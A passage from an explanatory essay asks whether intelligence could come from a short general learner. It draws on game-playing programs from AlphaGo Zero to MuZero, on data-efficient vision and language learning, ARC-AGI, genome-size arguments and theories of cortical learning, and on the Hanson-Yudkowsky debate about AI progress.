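After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. This score exaggerates the benefit of removing human knowledge, because the team had also improved the network. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

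AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and play-outs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. In another test, an identical network trained only on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. Human knowledge of Go therefore helped the learner at first but wasn't necessary in the long run.

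Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed more built-in knowledge in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections to get eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, and its settings were almost the same for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

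*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which also removed the rules of the game from the tree search. One network turns the current position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how a move would change that list, and a third uses the list to predict promising moves and the likely winner. MuZero searches through these predicted positions. The search is given the legal moves for the real position but not for the predicted ones, and it gets no signal when a predicted game has ended.

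| Program | Knowledge of Go supplied | Training | Result at Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Rules, symmetries, expert games, designed features | Several months | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, symmetries | 29 million games in 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | Rules | 21 million games in 34 hours | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero | Legal moves in the real position | A million training steps | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero |

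All four also had tree search and a network laid out to match the grid of the board.

AlphaZero made up for the missing knowledge with experience. It trained on 21 million games of Go, about 230 times as many as someone would play at five a day for fifty years. Generating them took 5,000 of Google's TPU chips 34 hours, or about 19 chip-years. AlphaZero also did roughly twice as much search in training as the version of AlphaGo Zero it beat, which had trained for three days, so we can't tell how well it would have done without the board's symmetries if it had used the same amount of search. MuZero used 1,000 newer TPUs to generate games and 16 to train its network.

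MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games from the picture on the screen, and beat the previous best program in 42 of them. It used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. It still scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human average was 4,753. A player of that game has to do many things right before the first reward, and more experience doesn't help a learner that never reaches a reward.

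### Marcus's objection

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disagreed. Marcus, a psychologist, treats what a mind can do as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition}=f(a,r,k,e),$$

where *a* stands for its built-in algorithms, *r* for its built-in ways of representing things, *k* for its built-in knowledge and *e* for its experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but *e*. The Go programs had tree search, the rules, and convolutional layers that detect the same pattern anywhere on the board. DeepMind's staff, many of whom knew Go well, had put all of these in. Marcus concluded that the programs showed the power of building in the right things.

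DeepMind's earlier Atari program had no tree search, and its board-game programs could not learn from a screen. Marcus also predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either kind of program. This was about half right. MuZero, which appeared the following year, needed the tree search that the Atari program lacked and additional networks for simulating positions, but unlike the board-game programs, it did not need the rules during its search.

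Removing the tree search shows how much it matters. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. At those ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for AlphaZero and for Leela, an open-source program built on the same ideas, using ratings from a tournament among chess programs.

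| Program | With search | Judging positions only | Suggesting moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2,470 | 1,992 | 1,777 |
| Leela | 2,858 | 2,418 | 2,292 |

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer with 270 million weights to play chess without search. It read each position as a line of text, so the board's grid layout was not built in. It reached a rating of 2,299 in the same tournament, far above AlphaZero's networks without search. But its training data still depended on search, because it learned from 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, which does search. Producing those evaluations would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

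The transformer also had a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, consider that label too generous because online ratings run well above in-person tournament ratings. They took a searchless network trained to imitate Leela's search and let it play against itself, again without search. Its score on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The network had already learned from search results, so this doesn't show what a learner could do without ever having been trained on them.

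Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, started from random weights and removed tree search from training altogether. Their program, KLENT, learned five board games by playing itself. In place of search it has a rule that stops it from changing its habits too abruptly or becoming too predictable. If *Q*(*a*) is its estimate of how well move *a* will turn out, and π(*a*) its current probability of playing the move, the new probability is proportional to

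$$\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)+\beta\log\pi(a)}{\alpha+\beta}\right).$$

Ota and colleagues set α to 0.03 and β to 0.1 for every game. With these settings, if two moves are equally likely at first and one looks better by 0.13, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the better move's probability rises to 73%. A program that always took the best-looking move would raise it to 100%.

KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% against fixed opponents after 75 million steps of simulated play, while the best version of AlphaZero in the comparison needed 300 million. The advantage was clearest in games with many legal moves, such as Hex and Go on a small board, where searching takes a lot of computation. Ota and colleagues don't claim that KLENT would be stronger with unlimited computing, and most of the other methods had far less training in this comparison than the original AlphaZero did.

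Search still makes these programs much stronger when they play, but a learner can reach a good standard without it. That weakens Marcus's suggestion that DeepMind could not have succeeded at complex board games without a built-in method for handling trees. However, a version of MuZero that learned *Ms. Pac-Man* without search improved more slowly and finished with a much lower score, which supports both MuZero's use of search and Marcus's view.

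Even the learning rule can come from experience, as it did with DiscoRL. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already presented a rule found by training only on toy problems, which also worked on Atari games.

For the LessWrong claim, tree search is a small addition, because the basic method fits on a page or two of code and works for every game in the series. Marcus expects other domains to need their own additions, such as geometry for vision, operations on grammatical trees for language, and a theory of other minds for social life. This is a larger worry for the claim, because enough of these additions would make the learner a long program.

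### Vision and intuitive physics

People often say that neural networks need far more data than animals to learn to see. Newly hatched chicks make a good comparison because they can walk on their first day and need no parents, so researchers can control everything they see. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes experiments in which each chick spent its first week in a chamber with a single virtual object, which rocked through a limited range of angles. The chick then chose between that object shown from new angles and an unfamiliar object shown from the familiar angles. A chick that had only memorised pictures would do badly. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that chicks learn to recognise objects from new angles after seeing only one object.

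*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) gave convolutional networks experience similar to the chicks'. The researchers moved a virtual chick around a copy of the chamber, built in a video-game engine, and trained the networks on the images from its viewpoint. The networks solved the same recognition task. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) repeated this with transformers, which lack the built-in assumption that a pattern can appear anywhere in an image. The transformers learned by treating images close together in time as related, and they also solved the task.

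Even a single object gives a chick a lot of data. At ten images a second for twelve hours a day, it would see about three million images in its first week. The networks also had an easier test. The researchers trained a small classifier to read the object's identity from a network's internal features, whereas a chick has to walk to the right screen. In the 2023 study, complete agents that had to move learned to approach the object, but most recognised it only from familiar angles, while nearly all the chicks recognised it from new ones. General methods were enough to extract the information from the images, but not to turn it into behaviour as reliably as a chick does.

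Knowledge of how objects behave could also be built in. Infants look longer at impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and psychologists use this to find out what infants expect. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applies the same idea to V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting the hidden parts of videos. It predicts a learned summary of each hidden part instead of every pixel. The researchers showed it pairs of videos, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event, and checked which gave the larger prediction error.

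V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys, where guessing would give 50%. On a second test, InfLevel, it scored only 62%. A small version with 115 million weights still did significantly better than chance, as did a version trained on a single week of video. Networks that predicted pixels did little better than guessing. So the choice of what to predict mattered a great deal, although it builds in no facts about objects.

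A week of the right video may not be enough for harder tests. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) trained V-JEPA on video from head cameras worn by small children. This did not significantly improve its performance on IntPhys 2, a harder successor to the first test. Children can also push, drop and chew things, which a model can't do when it learns only from recordings.

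### Grammar from little text

Linguists have long argued that children must be born with knowledge of grammar, because they hear too few sentences to work it out and almost nobody tells them which sentences are wrong. Yang and Piantadosi tested this in *One model for the learning of language* (2022) with a learner that has no built-in knowledge of grammar. Its hypotheses are programs, built from a few basic operations such as joining strings, choosing at random and letting a program call itself. It receives only correct strings and searches for their shortest two-part description, which consists of a program and the bits needed to encode the strings with its help, as in the definition of epiplexity.

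The second part is why the learner doesn't need examples of mistakes. Suppose every string in the language is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, and each extra pair is half as likely as the one before. The correct program then gives *aaabbb* a probability of 1/8, so the string takes 3 bits to encode. A program that allows any mixture of *a*'s and *b*'s, with each extra letter halving the probability of the length, also permits *aaabbb*. But it spreads its probability over many other strings, so this one takes 12 bits. If the correct program is 10 bits longer, its total length, including the encoded strings, is still shorter once the learner has seen *aaabbb* twice.

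The same learner worked out the rules behind nearly all of 74 artificial languages from small numbers of examples. Some of these languages require more memory than the standard rules for nesting phrases within phrases allow, and a few were simplified fragments of English with symbols for word classes. This is good evidence that a learner can find grammatical patterns without built-in grammar. But the rules it found were short programs, which a search can find by changing one piece at a time. A grammar with a vocabulary as large as the English Resource Grammar's would be far too long to find this way.

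Neural networks can handle real English, but they need much more data. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much less data they could learn from. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), its two main tracks limit training to 10 million and 100 million words, whereas current large models are typically trained on trillions. The larger limit is roughly what a child might hear by the early teens.

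GPT-BERT, the strongest entry in 2024, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. In BLiMP, one of the tests, a model must pick the grammatical sentence from two similar ones. GPT-BERT chose correctly 81.2% of the time with the smaller text allowance and 86.1% with the larger, while people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored 54.6% and 58.4%, where guessing gives 50%. A model with no built-in grammatical rules can therefore learn most of the grammar in BLiMP from about as many words as a child encounters, but much less of the world knowledge in the other test.

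Computation made up for some of the missing text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules let a model read its text ten times but set no limit on computation. Human ingenuity also helped. The 2025 winner of the smaller track's language-processing ranking used a method people had devised, changing which words it hid as training went on. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that with so little data, a model's inductive bias dominates the result.

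These tricks might also suit English better than other languages. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which should help to test this.

### Small networks on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models are trained on much of the internet before they attempt the puzzles. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) instead uses CompressARC, a network of 76,000 weights that has had no training before it is given a puzzle.

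CompressARC starts from random weights for every puzzle. It searches for a short description of the given grids, where the length includes both the network and the corrections to its output, and then reads the missing grid off the result. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so all 400 would take between five and six days.

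The network had no training data, but it did have built-in knowledge. Liao and Gu designed it so that swapping two colours, reordering the examples, or rotating or reflecting the grids would not affect how it reasons. They also gave it operations for passing information along rows, columns and diagonals, which suit many ARC puzzles but would be of little use for understanding speech. The network learned by compression, but its designers had studied the puzzles, and their choices determined what would be easy to compress.

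The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described in *Less is More* (2025), has 7 million weights. It produces a first answer and repeatedly improves it with the same small network. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than several language models with thousands of times as many weights. Its knowledge of symmetry came from the training data, which included about a thousand altered copies of each puzzle with the colours swapped or the grids turned. The model also trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on the test answers, and learned a separate label for each puzzle, so it needs more training before it can attempt a new one.

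Large models have since scored much higher. Google reported in February 2026 that its Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Such models have far longer descriptions than the small networks, with more complex code and more weights, and they need far more data. But they are much more general, since nobody designed their networks around coloured grids and they can also write a letter with the same weights.

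### Workflows around language models

Designers can also add knowledge after training, by wrapping a language model in a workflow that specifies what to do at each stage. The company Poetiq did this for ARC-AGI-2 with Gemini 3 Pro. Its program prompts the model for a solution in code, runs the code on the example grids, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt. In tests by the ARC Prize Foundation in December 2025, this raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to about $31 a puzzle. The workflow added a useful method, but it also involved spending about 38 times as much on computing.

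The advantage didn't last. Later that month OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% without Poetiq's workflow, and Deep Think scored 84.6% two months after that. This is the pattern Sutton describes in *The Bitter Lesson*, although models such as Deep Think themselves use a lot of computing on each answer. On one puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000.

A workflow can also help on one task and make no difference on another. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Its technical report describes a workflow that took Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to nearly full marks on one game. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the workflow. Someone who tested only the first game would have thought the workflow was generally useful.

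### From one domain to all of them

Marcus made a similar point about removing knowledge. If a small amount of machinery is enough for Go, chess and shogi, it may well be enough for other two-player games in which nothing is hidden, but the evidence gets weaker as tasks become less similar to these. AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, whereas nobody can simulate marriages or court cases that way.

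We can put limits on what follows for a general learner. Let ℓ_i be the length of the shortest program that learns domain *i* with a given amount of data and computing, and let ℓ_all be the length of the shortest program that learns every domain on the same terms. Then, roughly,

$$\max_i \ell_i\;\le\;\ell_{\text{all}}\;\le\;\sum_i \ell_i + c.$$

The shortest general learner is at least as long as the shortest learner for the hardest domain, since it has to learn that domain too. It is at most as long as all the separate learners combined, plus a short program of length *c* that chooses among them. If there are a thousand domains and each needs a 72,000-bit learner, the shortest general learner could be anywhere from 72,000 bits to 72 million bits plus *c*.

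Each successful experiment gives an upper limit on one of the ℓ_i, but it doesn't measure how much the learners for different domains have in common, which determines where in this range the general learner falls. Failures are also inconclusive, because a program that stops working when someone removes a part might work again with a different part, as KLENT did without tree search. A better test would be to freeze the learner's code first and then try it on domains its designers hadn't considered.

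## Biological evidence from genomes and brains

The human brain comes close to passing such a test. Our genome had nearly its present form long before anyone read a book, drove a car or solved an equation, yet people learn to do all three. The genome's length also limits how much of the brain's design we can inherit through DNA, and people who think general intelligence is simple often cite this low limit.

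### How many bits are in a genome?

DNA is a chain of base pairs. There are four possibilities for each, so recording one takes two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which gives

$$3\times10^{9}\times 2 = 6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits},$$

or 750 megabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome's capacity to about an hour of streaming video.

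Much of the human genome probably does nothing. Less than 2% of it codes for proteins, and comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth, or 600 million bits, including the sequences that switch genes on and off. Biologists disagree about how much of the genome is functional because they disagree about what counts as a function. Total length is a poor guide to an animal's abilities, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours.

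Listing the brain's connections would take far more space than the genome has. Zador assumes 10^11 neurons with a thousand connections each, or 10^14 connections. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, so the list would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. This is about 600,000 times as many bits as the genome holds and 6 million times as many as its functional tenth holds.

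By contrast, the genome of the small worm *C. elegans* is large enough to hold a table showing which of its neurons connect to which. The worm has 302 neurons, so the table needs only about 90,000 bits. Its genome has 200 million bits, more than two thousand times as many.

### Nielsen's calculation

*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gets a smaller number by starting from the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA.

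| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Base pairs that differ | 125 million out of 3 billion | Comparison of the two genomes |
| Bits in the difference | 250 million | Two bits per base pair, ignoring any repetition |
| Bits that concern the brain | 125 million | A guess that the brain accounts for half |
| Equivalent in English | 25 million words | About one bit per letter |

The result is about thirty times as long as the King James Bible, or about 520,000 lines of C at thirty characters a line.

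Nielsen says that nobody knows the brain's share and assumes a half only for the sake of argument. A more important guess is that the main principles of human thought lie in the DNA we do not share with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are impressive thinkers, and Nielsen admits that the human brain might be a minor upgrade of theirs. In that case, the 125 million bits would leave out most of the design. The calculation also counts genetic differences that have no effect on the animal, probably the majority, and omits where in the genome each difference belongs.

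Nielsen concludes that a group of people could one day understand the principles behind the brain, but doesn't expect anyone to find a program of up to a thousand lines that produces artificial intelligence. Nielsen still recommends acting as though such a program exists, but only because optimists discover more. The LessWrong commenter's few hundred lines would be well under this limit.

### Rules instead of a list

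The arithmetic does show that the human genome cannot list the brain's connections. It must contain rules for growing them, just as a short program can contain a rule for the primes. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which produces a grid of any size. Other rules can help growing nerve fibres find their targets using molecules on the surfaces of other cells.

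Von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe (2022), in *A Theory of Natural Intelligence*, argue that the brain must therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity and a very regular structure. They think most of this structure comes from self-organisation, and they take the growth of nerve fibres from the eye as their model. The fibres reach the brain in more or less random order. Activity in the cells then changes the connections, which in turn changes the activity, until the fibres form an orderly map of the retina.

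But some of the wiring may be random. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Steven Byrnes (2026), a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that the wiring is probably random for the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, small neurons that mix incoming signals. The connections of similar cells in fruit flies differ even between genetically identical individuals. Random wiring makes a complete description of the brain longer without adding anything the genome has to specify, just as coin flips have high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no epiplexity. So a small genome limits how much structure a brain can inherit through DNA, but not the Kolmogorov complexity of the finished brain.

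### What the argument leaves open

A limit of 600 million bits is still more than 8,000 times the length of 300 lines of C. Much of the functional DNA is for kidneys, bones and the basic chemistry of cells, and nobody knows how much of it is for the brain. But even 1% would be 6 million bits, or 25,000 lines of C. These figures provide no evidence for a program as short as a few hundred lines, but they don't refute the LessWrong claim either, because the brain's design might have a much shorter description that evolution never found.

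A compact genome can also hold a lot of specialised knowledge. The English Resource Grammar had 45,000 lines in 2000, or about 11 million bits, so 600 million bits could hold more than fifty programs of that length. A genome of this size could therefore specify a brain that is a collection of specialised tools built by evolution.

DNA is not the only source of information either. We can adapt the earlier limit for trained systems to a newborn's brain:

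$$K(\text{brain})\le \ell(\text{genome})+\ell(\text{egg cell and womb})+\ell(\text{chance events})+c,$$

where *c* covers the laws of physics and a routine for simulating growth. DNA does nothing without a working cell to read it. In the terms of the invariance theorem, a genome is a program in a language that only cells can run, and we have measured the program without its interpreter. The interpreter may add little, since the mother's genes produced most of the egg's machinery, but nobody has measured it. Running the program also takes months of chemistry, which would require an enormous amount of computation to simulate.

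An adult brain also has years of experience. Von der Malsburg and colleagues cite an estimate that people store one or two bits a second in permanent memory, or a few billion bits in a long life. That is about as much information as the whole genome contains, and the raw input from the senses is far larger.

### One learning method in the cortex

We can't tell from genome length alone whether the inherited design is mostly a general learner or mostly special tools. Experiments on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are more informative. In 2000 a team led by Mriganka Sur reported rewiring newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. They also formed a map of these angles like the one in the visual cortex, but less orderly. The ferrets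 could learn to respond differently to lights in different places.

Nielsen finds this astonishing but considers it only limited evidence for a common principle, because the behavioural tests measured only very crude vision. The experiment shows that part of the auditory cortex can learn a visual task, but not that it learns it as well as the visual cortex does.

The AI writer Jacob Cannell goes further and describes the brain as a "universal learning machine". He hypothesises that people learn all their important mental skills and inherit only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. He also cites blind people who find their way by listening to echoes and process them largely in the visual cortex.

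A critic replied that each region of the cortex does much the same job in everyone, and that damage to one region can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces. Cannell attributed the consistent layout to where signals enter the cortex, since those from the eyes arrive at the visual cortex. Damage also destroys whatever the region has learned, and patients often recover with retraining. But if the cortex were fully interchangeable, another region should take over in people born without a working one, and the critic had asked why this doesn't always happen.

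Byrnes hypothesises more specifically that more than 90% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", including the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a deeper region involved in choosing actions). On this view, these regions start out useless to the animal, like a neural network with random weights, and improve only with experience. They still inherit learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as learning speed.

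Learning from scratch does not imply a simple learner. Byrnes points out that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms could also learn from scratch. The separate case for simplicity rests partly on how similar the cortex looks throughout. Its three-layered and six-layered parts blend into each other, which makes sense if they run variants of one algorithm. Byrnes also argues that people could invent quantum mechanics, which is nothing like the problems our ancestors faced, only because their learning method relies on very general regularities, such as that things are often made of other things.

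That second argument is persuasive evidence that the method is general but weaker evidence that it is short, since a general method can have many parts. Byrnes accepts that the layout may be fairly complicated and cites a study that distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex. Some of this complexity may be unnecessary for intelligence, because infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage.

### Many specialised mechanisms

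Marvin Minsky took nearly the opposite view. In his Society of Mind theory, intelligence comes from many simple but very different processes working together. He said its power comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". As evidence, he cited the brain's hundreds of regions, many with distinct structures and functions. Nielsen also mentions behaviours found in every human culture, such as music, dance and the use of verbs, as possible signs of specialised circuits.

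Nielsen doesn't think this rules out a simple explanation, because different structures can come from common principles, just as gravity explains the motions of both comets and planets. That is a fair reply to Minsky's argument, but it shows only that a common principle is possible, and someone still has to find it.

Newborn animals are better evidence. Zador notes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. These animals have had too little experience of the task to have learned such specific behaviour.

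Zador explains why evolution would favour innate abilities. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the two are otherwise equal, more of the first species will survive the month. Learning has an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, or when the animal needs facts that its genes can't supply, such as where the local fruit trees are. Innate abilities and learning often work together. For example, rats are born with a tendency to form mental maps and fill them in by exploring.

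Zador describes evolution as a slow kind of learning from the lives of many generations of ancestors. An animal gets from its genome some of what a neural network gets from its training data. It is therefore misleading to compare a newborn with an untrained network and conclude that the newborn simply has a better learning algorithm.

Byrnes replies that the brainstem, at the base of the brain, can handle behaviour that has to work from birth. Mice have a circuit there that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run. The cortex could still learn from scratch, a possibility Byrnes says Zador's paper does not discuss. Tests on human infants are hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. But the reply fits the animal evidence well, and it means that competence at birth tells us little about the cortex.

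Zador also concluded in 2019 that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. Language models have since weakened this argument, because they can do a lot of human intellectual work with a design that is only loosely based on the brain.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested how much skill a small genome can pass on. They used one neural network to do a task and a much smaller one as its genome. The small network receives labels for two neurons in the large one and returns the weight of the connection between them. It therefore contains a rule for the weights instead of a list. Training works like this:

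1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the ones the small network produces.
4. Train the large network briefly again and return to step 2.

Finally, the researchers generated a large network from the small one and tested it before giving it any training of its own. The table shows the results for recognising pictures, playing BeamRider (an Atari shooting game) and controlling HalfCheetah (a simulated animal that has to run).

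| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Performance at "birth" | Performance after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | About 3,500-fold | Nearly the trained level | – |
| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level | – |

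The compression sometimes improved behaviour. HalfCheetah networks with ordinary training often learned to move oddly, such as by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while the compressed ones ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by 50%, because they had no odd gait to unlearn.

In the photograph test, the compressed networks started from a higher level but, to the researchers' surprise, did not learn faster. A genome for digits did not help with pictures of clothing and slightly slowed learning. A genome for photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did. When the researchers transferred only the early layers, which detect simple visual features, the genome helped more than direct copying. So the method passed on particular skills and some general knowledge of images, but not a better way of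 learning.

This supports the idea that a compact genome can hold many instincts. The small network for digits has 1,973 numbers, or about 63,000 bits at 32 bits each, so 600 million bits could hold about 9,500 networks of that size. But 63,000 bits is also most of the length of 300 lines of C, and it provides only the ability to read digits. A shorter description may exist, since the experiment with 290 random directions needed only 9,280 bits to reach 90%.

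Compression of up to 3,500-fold is also far less than the 600,000-fold gap between the human genome and the brain's wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the method could compress much further, because the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But that minimum is only the space needed to label the neurons, and a genome that small may not produce useful weights. The procedure also copies what each large network learns back into its genome, which animals can't do, so the experiments show what a small genome can hold but not how evolution would find it.

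Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation (2025)* describes work by Christoph Stöckl, Dominik Lang and Wolfgang Maass, who evolved only the connection probabilities between cell types and got networks that could control movement without learning. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck (2026)* reports that small genomes also produced networks with memory, which performed as well as directly trained networks on two tasks and were much more compressible.

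### A simple learner with complicated drives

If most of the brain learns from scratch, something has to determine what it learns. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2026) attributes this role to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make up most of what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem. These regions contain inborn reactions and send rewards and other training signals to the learning regions. Byrnes compares their contents to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles specific requirements, such as which tax form to attach in California. The brain's equivalents include getting goosebumps when cold and reducing fertility when food is short.

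On this view, people and squirrels have similar learning systems but different rewards. A squirrel's brainstem might reward it for burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone supports the theory and adds play, exploration and social bonding as examples of rewarded behaviour. Reproduction itself could not serve as the reward, because it comes too late to teach a young animal.

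Social drives are particularly hard to build this way. Suppose a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague they admire. The genome can't link shame directly to admired colleagues, because the scientist learned that concept and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes proposes that some learned circuits, called Thought Assessors, predict what the inborn circuits are about to do. For example, an inborn circuit might detect slight danger in a safe setting, as in tickling, and make a baby laugh. A Thought Assessor learns which thoughts come before laughter, so a joke can later set off the same reaction. Byrnes suspects there are hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

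Recent maps of cell types in the mouse brain fit this division. According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), the cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but repeat a limited set of types, while deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety. If a larger cortex is mostly more copies of the same parts, it needs few new genetic instructions. This would help explain how the human cortex grew so quickly after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

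Several independent teams produced the maps, but the interpretation is not independent of Byrnes, whom the paper credits with inspiring it. The number of cell types is only an indirect measure of program length, because one type could take part in a complicated algorithm and many types could follow variations on a simple rule. Nobody has worked out how many bits of the genome specify the learner and how many specify the drives. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

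If the theory is right, the LessWrong commenter was partly right about people, since the general part of the human mind would be comparatively simple and much of the inherited complexity would lie behind things like humour and status. But a machine may not need human drives to understand them. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can make elaborate plans and manipulate other people despite seeming to lack some of the usual social instincts. Byrnes expects an AGI to need something like curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language, and thinks these might be fairly easy to program. Language models have already learned a good deal about jokes and status from text written by people who had those drives.

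## Predictions about AGI drawn from simplicity, checked against events

Since at least 2008, people have used arguments like these to predict how AGI will arrive. General models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. These systems can't yet do everything human experts can, so most forecasts of AGI's date remain open, but we can already check forecasts of how people would get this far.

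### Insights or accumulated content?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began a debate later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a "FOOM", in which a single AI would improve itself within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else on Earth. He expected this because he thought intelligence depends mainly on architecture, meaning the design of a mind and its ways of learning. He thought that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them major, separated the AI of the time from human level. He cited humans as evidence, since their better design lets them outcompete species that have existed for millions of years longer.

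Hanson thought that powerful insights about architecture were rare, and that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which a large community accumulates over time. He attributed human power mainly to content, meaning everything people have learned and passed on. He argued that the rest of us would still outcompete humans who had better-designed brains but lived isolated in a forest. He therefore expected AI to improve gradually across the whole economy.

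One specific thing they disagreed about was Cyc. In a 2008 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson defended Lenat's view that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and thought AIs could use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. One reader asked whether an AI might skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web.

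That is roughly what happened. Language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc, so Yudkowsky, who thought Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world, was clearly right about it. Hanson was wrong about the form that human content would take, but whether an AI needs a great deal of it is a separate question.

### AlphaGo Zero and the rest of the economy

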